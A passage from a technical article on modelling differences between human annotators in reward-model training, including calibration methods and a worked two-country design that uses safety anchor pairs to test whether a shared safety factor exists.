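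They tested this on the altered HH-RLHF data, in which half of the simulated annotators judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three different reward models predicted its choices on the other kind with slightly under 55% accuracy. Accuracy rose as the researchers gave the groups more of each other's prompts. Training a model to hide which group had judged a response also helped, but only when the groups' prompts overlapped. The researchers gave the models each annotator's aim, which a developer usually would not know.

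Overlap between people is not enough if the same qualities always occur together in the responses. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on test data with a negative correlation. A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. The same could happen if the safer response were always the less useful one.

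A crossed design, in which every annotator judges the same varied set of comparisons, provides both kinds of overlap and the covariances between comparisons that factor models need. With 1,000 people and 350 comparisons, it would require 350,000 judgements. A design that needs fewer judgements gives everyone a shared block of comparisons and divides the rest among them.

Crossing also means that people will judge answers to questions they would never ask, and they may have no real preference between those answers. Repeating a few comparisons helps detect this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that such checks need not be too expensive because repeating a small subset can be informative, although nobody knows the minimum needed.

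### Calibrating raters

Statistical models of raters can correct for differences in how people use a scale. *PEBS* takes the score r̂ from an existing reward model and predicts annotator u's rating as

α_u·r̂(x,y) + β_u.

The offset β_u is the person's baseline, and the slope α_u is how many points their rating rises for each extra point of reward. A few ratings give poor estimates of these values, so the method pulls each person's estimates towards the population average. If slopes have a variance of 1 across people and one person's estimated slope has an error variance of 3, the method moves that estimate three-quarters of the way to the average.

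On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or by 8.58%. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%. Most of the PRISM gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% on their own. Offsets cancel out when two responses are compared, so this part of the gain does not help predict which response a person prefers. Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters, and the method needs about five ratings from a person before it predicts better than the pooled calibration.

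PEBS calibrates the shared score r̂ to each person with a positive slope α_u and an offset. This never changes the order of two responses, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it, and PEBS can't represent two people who rank the same responses differently. It also can't identify a factor, because if r̂ is a mixture of safety and style, α_u multiplies the whole mixture. A large slope could mean that the person cares about safety, cares about style or uses more of the scale.

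*VetScore* (2026) applies a rater model to a more specific question. Its annotators scored the potential for harm in claims from answers about veterinary medicine, and the model estimated each claim's harm potential and each annotator's severity on one scale. This adjusts for strict and lenient annotators, but the factor is about harm because the annotators were asked about harm.

### A small design from start to finish

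Suppose a developer wants to know whether people in two countries, A and B, all give physical safety a positive weight. This is the common-sign meaning of a shared factor. The developer recruits 500 people in each country, and everyone judges the same 20 comparisons in random order:

- four anchor pairs, in which changing one detail makes a response dangerous (a drug dose, a mixture of cleaning products, a cooking time for chicken and a step in an electrical repair);
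- four pairs with an equally large but harmless factual error;
- six pairs of equally safe and accurate responses, two each for length, confidence and warmth;
- six ordinary pairs of responses from language models, which differ in safety and in other ways.

The anchor pairs appear again at the end to measure consistency. Annotators then say which response in each anchor pair is more likely to injure someone. This question comes last so that it doesn't draw attention to safety during the earlier comparisons. At a minute per comparison, the 24,000 choices take 400 hours. Wages would be about $3,600 at $9.09 an hour, the top of the range Dai and colleagues reported for their workers. Writing the pairs could easily cost more.

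The model for annotator u in country g is

log-odds = a_u·ΔS_m + c_u·ΔE_m + w_u·Δf_m + γ_gm.

Here ΔE is the difference in accuracy, c_u is the weight on it, and f contains length, confidence and warmth. The developer sets ΔS to zero in the harmless-error and style pairs and to 1 in one anchor pair, which fixes the unit. The country-specific terms γ are zero in all controlled pairs but free in country B's ordinary pairs. The averages and covariances of the weights can differ between countries.

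To test invariance, the developer first checks whether letting the loadings (ΔS, ΔE and Δf) differ between countries improves the fit. If it doesn't, the developer then frees γ for country B in three of the four anchor pairs, keeping the fourth fixed to preserve the scale. If the anchors work the same way in both countries, twice the gain in log-likelihood will exceed 7.8 only about 5% of the time.

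The table shows the average log-odds of choosing the correct response, with three possible results for country B. Every anchor pair has a safety difference of 1.

| | A | B cares less | B differs on two pairs | B does not care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug dose | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cleaning products | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
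| Electrical repair | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average safety weight | 1.5 | 1 | Depends on the anchors | 0 |

If B cares less, the anchors agree and both averages are positive. This is compatible with a common sign but not with equal weights.

If B differs on two pairs, the test fails, because no single safety weight reproduces all four results. The final question helps to explain the failure. If people in B can't tell which chicken recipe is dangerous, that pair is a bad anchor and the developer should replace it. If they recognise every danger, they seem to care about poisoning but not about infection or electric shocks, which would count against a single safety factor shared by both countries.

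If people in B don't care about safety, the anchors pass the invariance test and the average weight is zero. This counts against a common factor if people in B recognise the dangers as often as people in A. If they don't, all four anchors may have failed in the same way, which the test can't detect.

The average could be positive even if some people prefer danger. Someone who gives neither safety nor accuracy a negative weight should have at most a 50% chance of choosing the dangerous response in each anchor pair. If the errors in a person's choices are independent, at most one in 16 such people, or about 31 of 500, would choose it in all four pairs. If 60 people in a country did so and knew which responses were dangerous, some of them would almost certainly have a negative weight. The common-sign claim would then be false, even if the average were positive in both countries.

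The ordinary pairs test whether the factor extends beyond the anchors. If it does, people with larger safety weights should more often choose the response that independent experts consider less likely to cause injury. If they do so in A but not in B, the anchors measure something narrower in B, such as alertness to wrong numbers.

### What to report

Builders of reward models should report results that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Predicted choice probabilities for specific comparisons and each annotator's total reward differences stay the same under both rotation and shifts. A statement such as "the average safety weight is 1.5" is meaningful only alongside the constraints that fix the axis, its unit and its zero.

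Contrasts between pairs are also useful because they don't depend on which pair is the anchor, provided both pairs have the same safety difference. Where B differs on two pairs, the gap between the countries is 0 for the drug dose and −1.5 for the chicken, so the difference is 1.5 with either anchor.

A study should test its model on people and comparisons the model has not seen, and report errors by group and separately for pairs that differ in safety. If those pairs are pooled with the rest, good predictions about style can hide bad ones about danger. In the PEBS results, the overall error fell while predictions for more than a quarter of raters got worse, so an average isn't enough. How often people change their answers when a comparison is repeated gives a rough idea of how much of the error any model could remove.

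Finally, developers should publish the anchor pairs and refit the model with different subsets of them. In the same example, B's average safety weight is 1.5 if the anchors are the dose and the cleaning products, but 0 if they are the chicken and the electrical repair. Reporting only one of these figures would hide the main finding, which is that B's weight depends on the choice of anchors.

### Who chooses the anchors?

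A critic could object that whoever chooses the anchors also chooses the definition of safety. The four anchors in the design all concern physical injury. Someone who thinks safety includes protection from humiliation would find them incomplete, because the resulting factor might give humiliating responses a perfect score. Better statistics would not fix this, because the model would already be measuring what its designers specified.

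The objection is correct, but a method without anchors still selects an axis through a penalty, a sparsity assumption or the mix of people and prompts in the data. Those choices also affect what counts as safety in the model, and they are much harder for an outsider to recognise. Anyone can read an anchor pair, object to it and refit the model with another.

Choosing a definition also doesn't guarantee the result. If the designers define safety as avoiding injury, the data could still show that people in one or both countries don't care about injury, or that concern about doses doesn't go with concern about wiring.

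The developer can also let each group write its own anchors, then have everyone judge all of them. If two groups' anchors lead to the same factor, it matters little who wrote them. If one set is about injury and the other about humiliation, and people's weights on the two are only weakly related, the developer should report two factors and name each after what its anchors contain. Someone still has to decide which groups to invite, and any harm that no group includes will be missing from the result.
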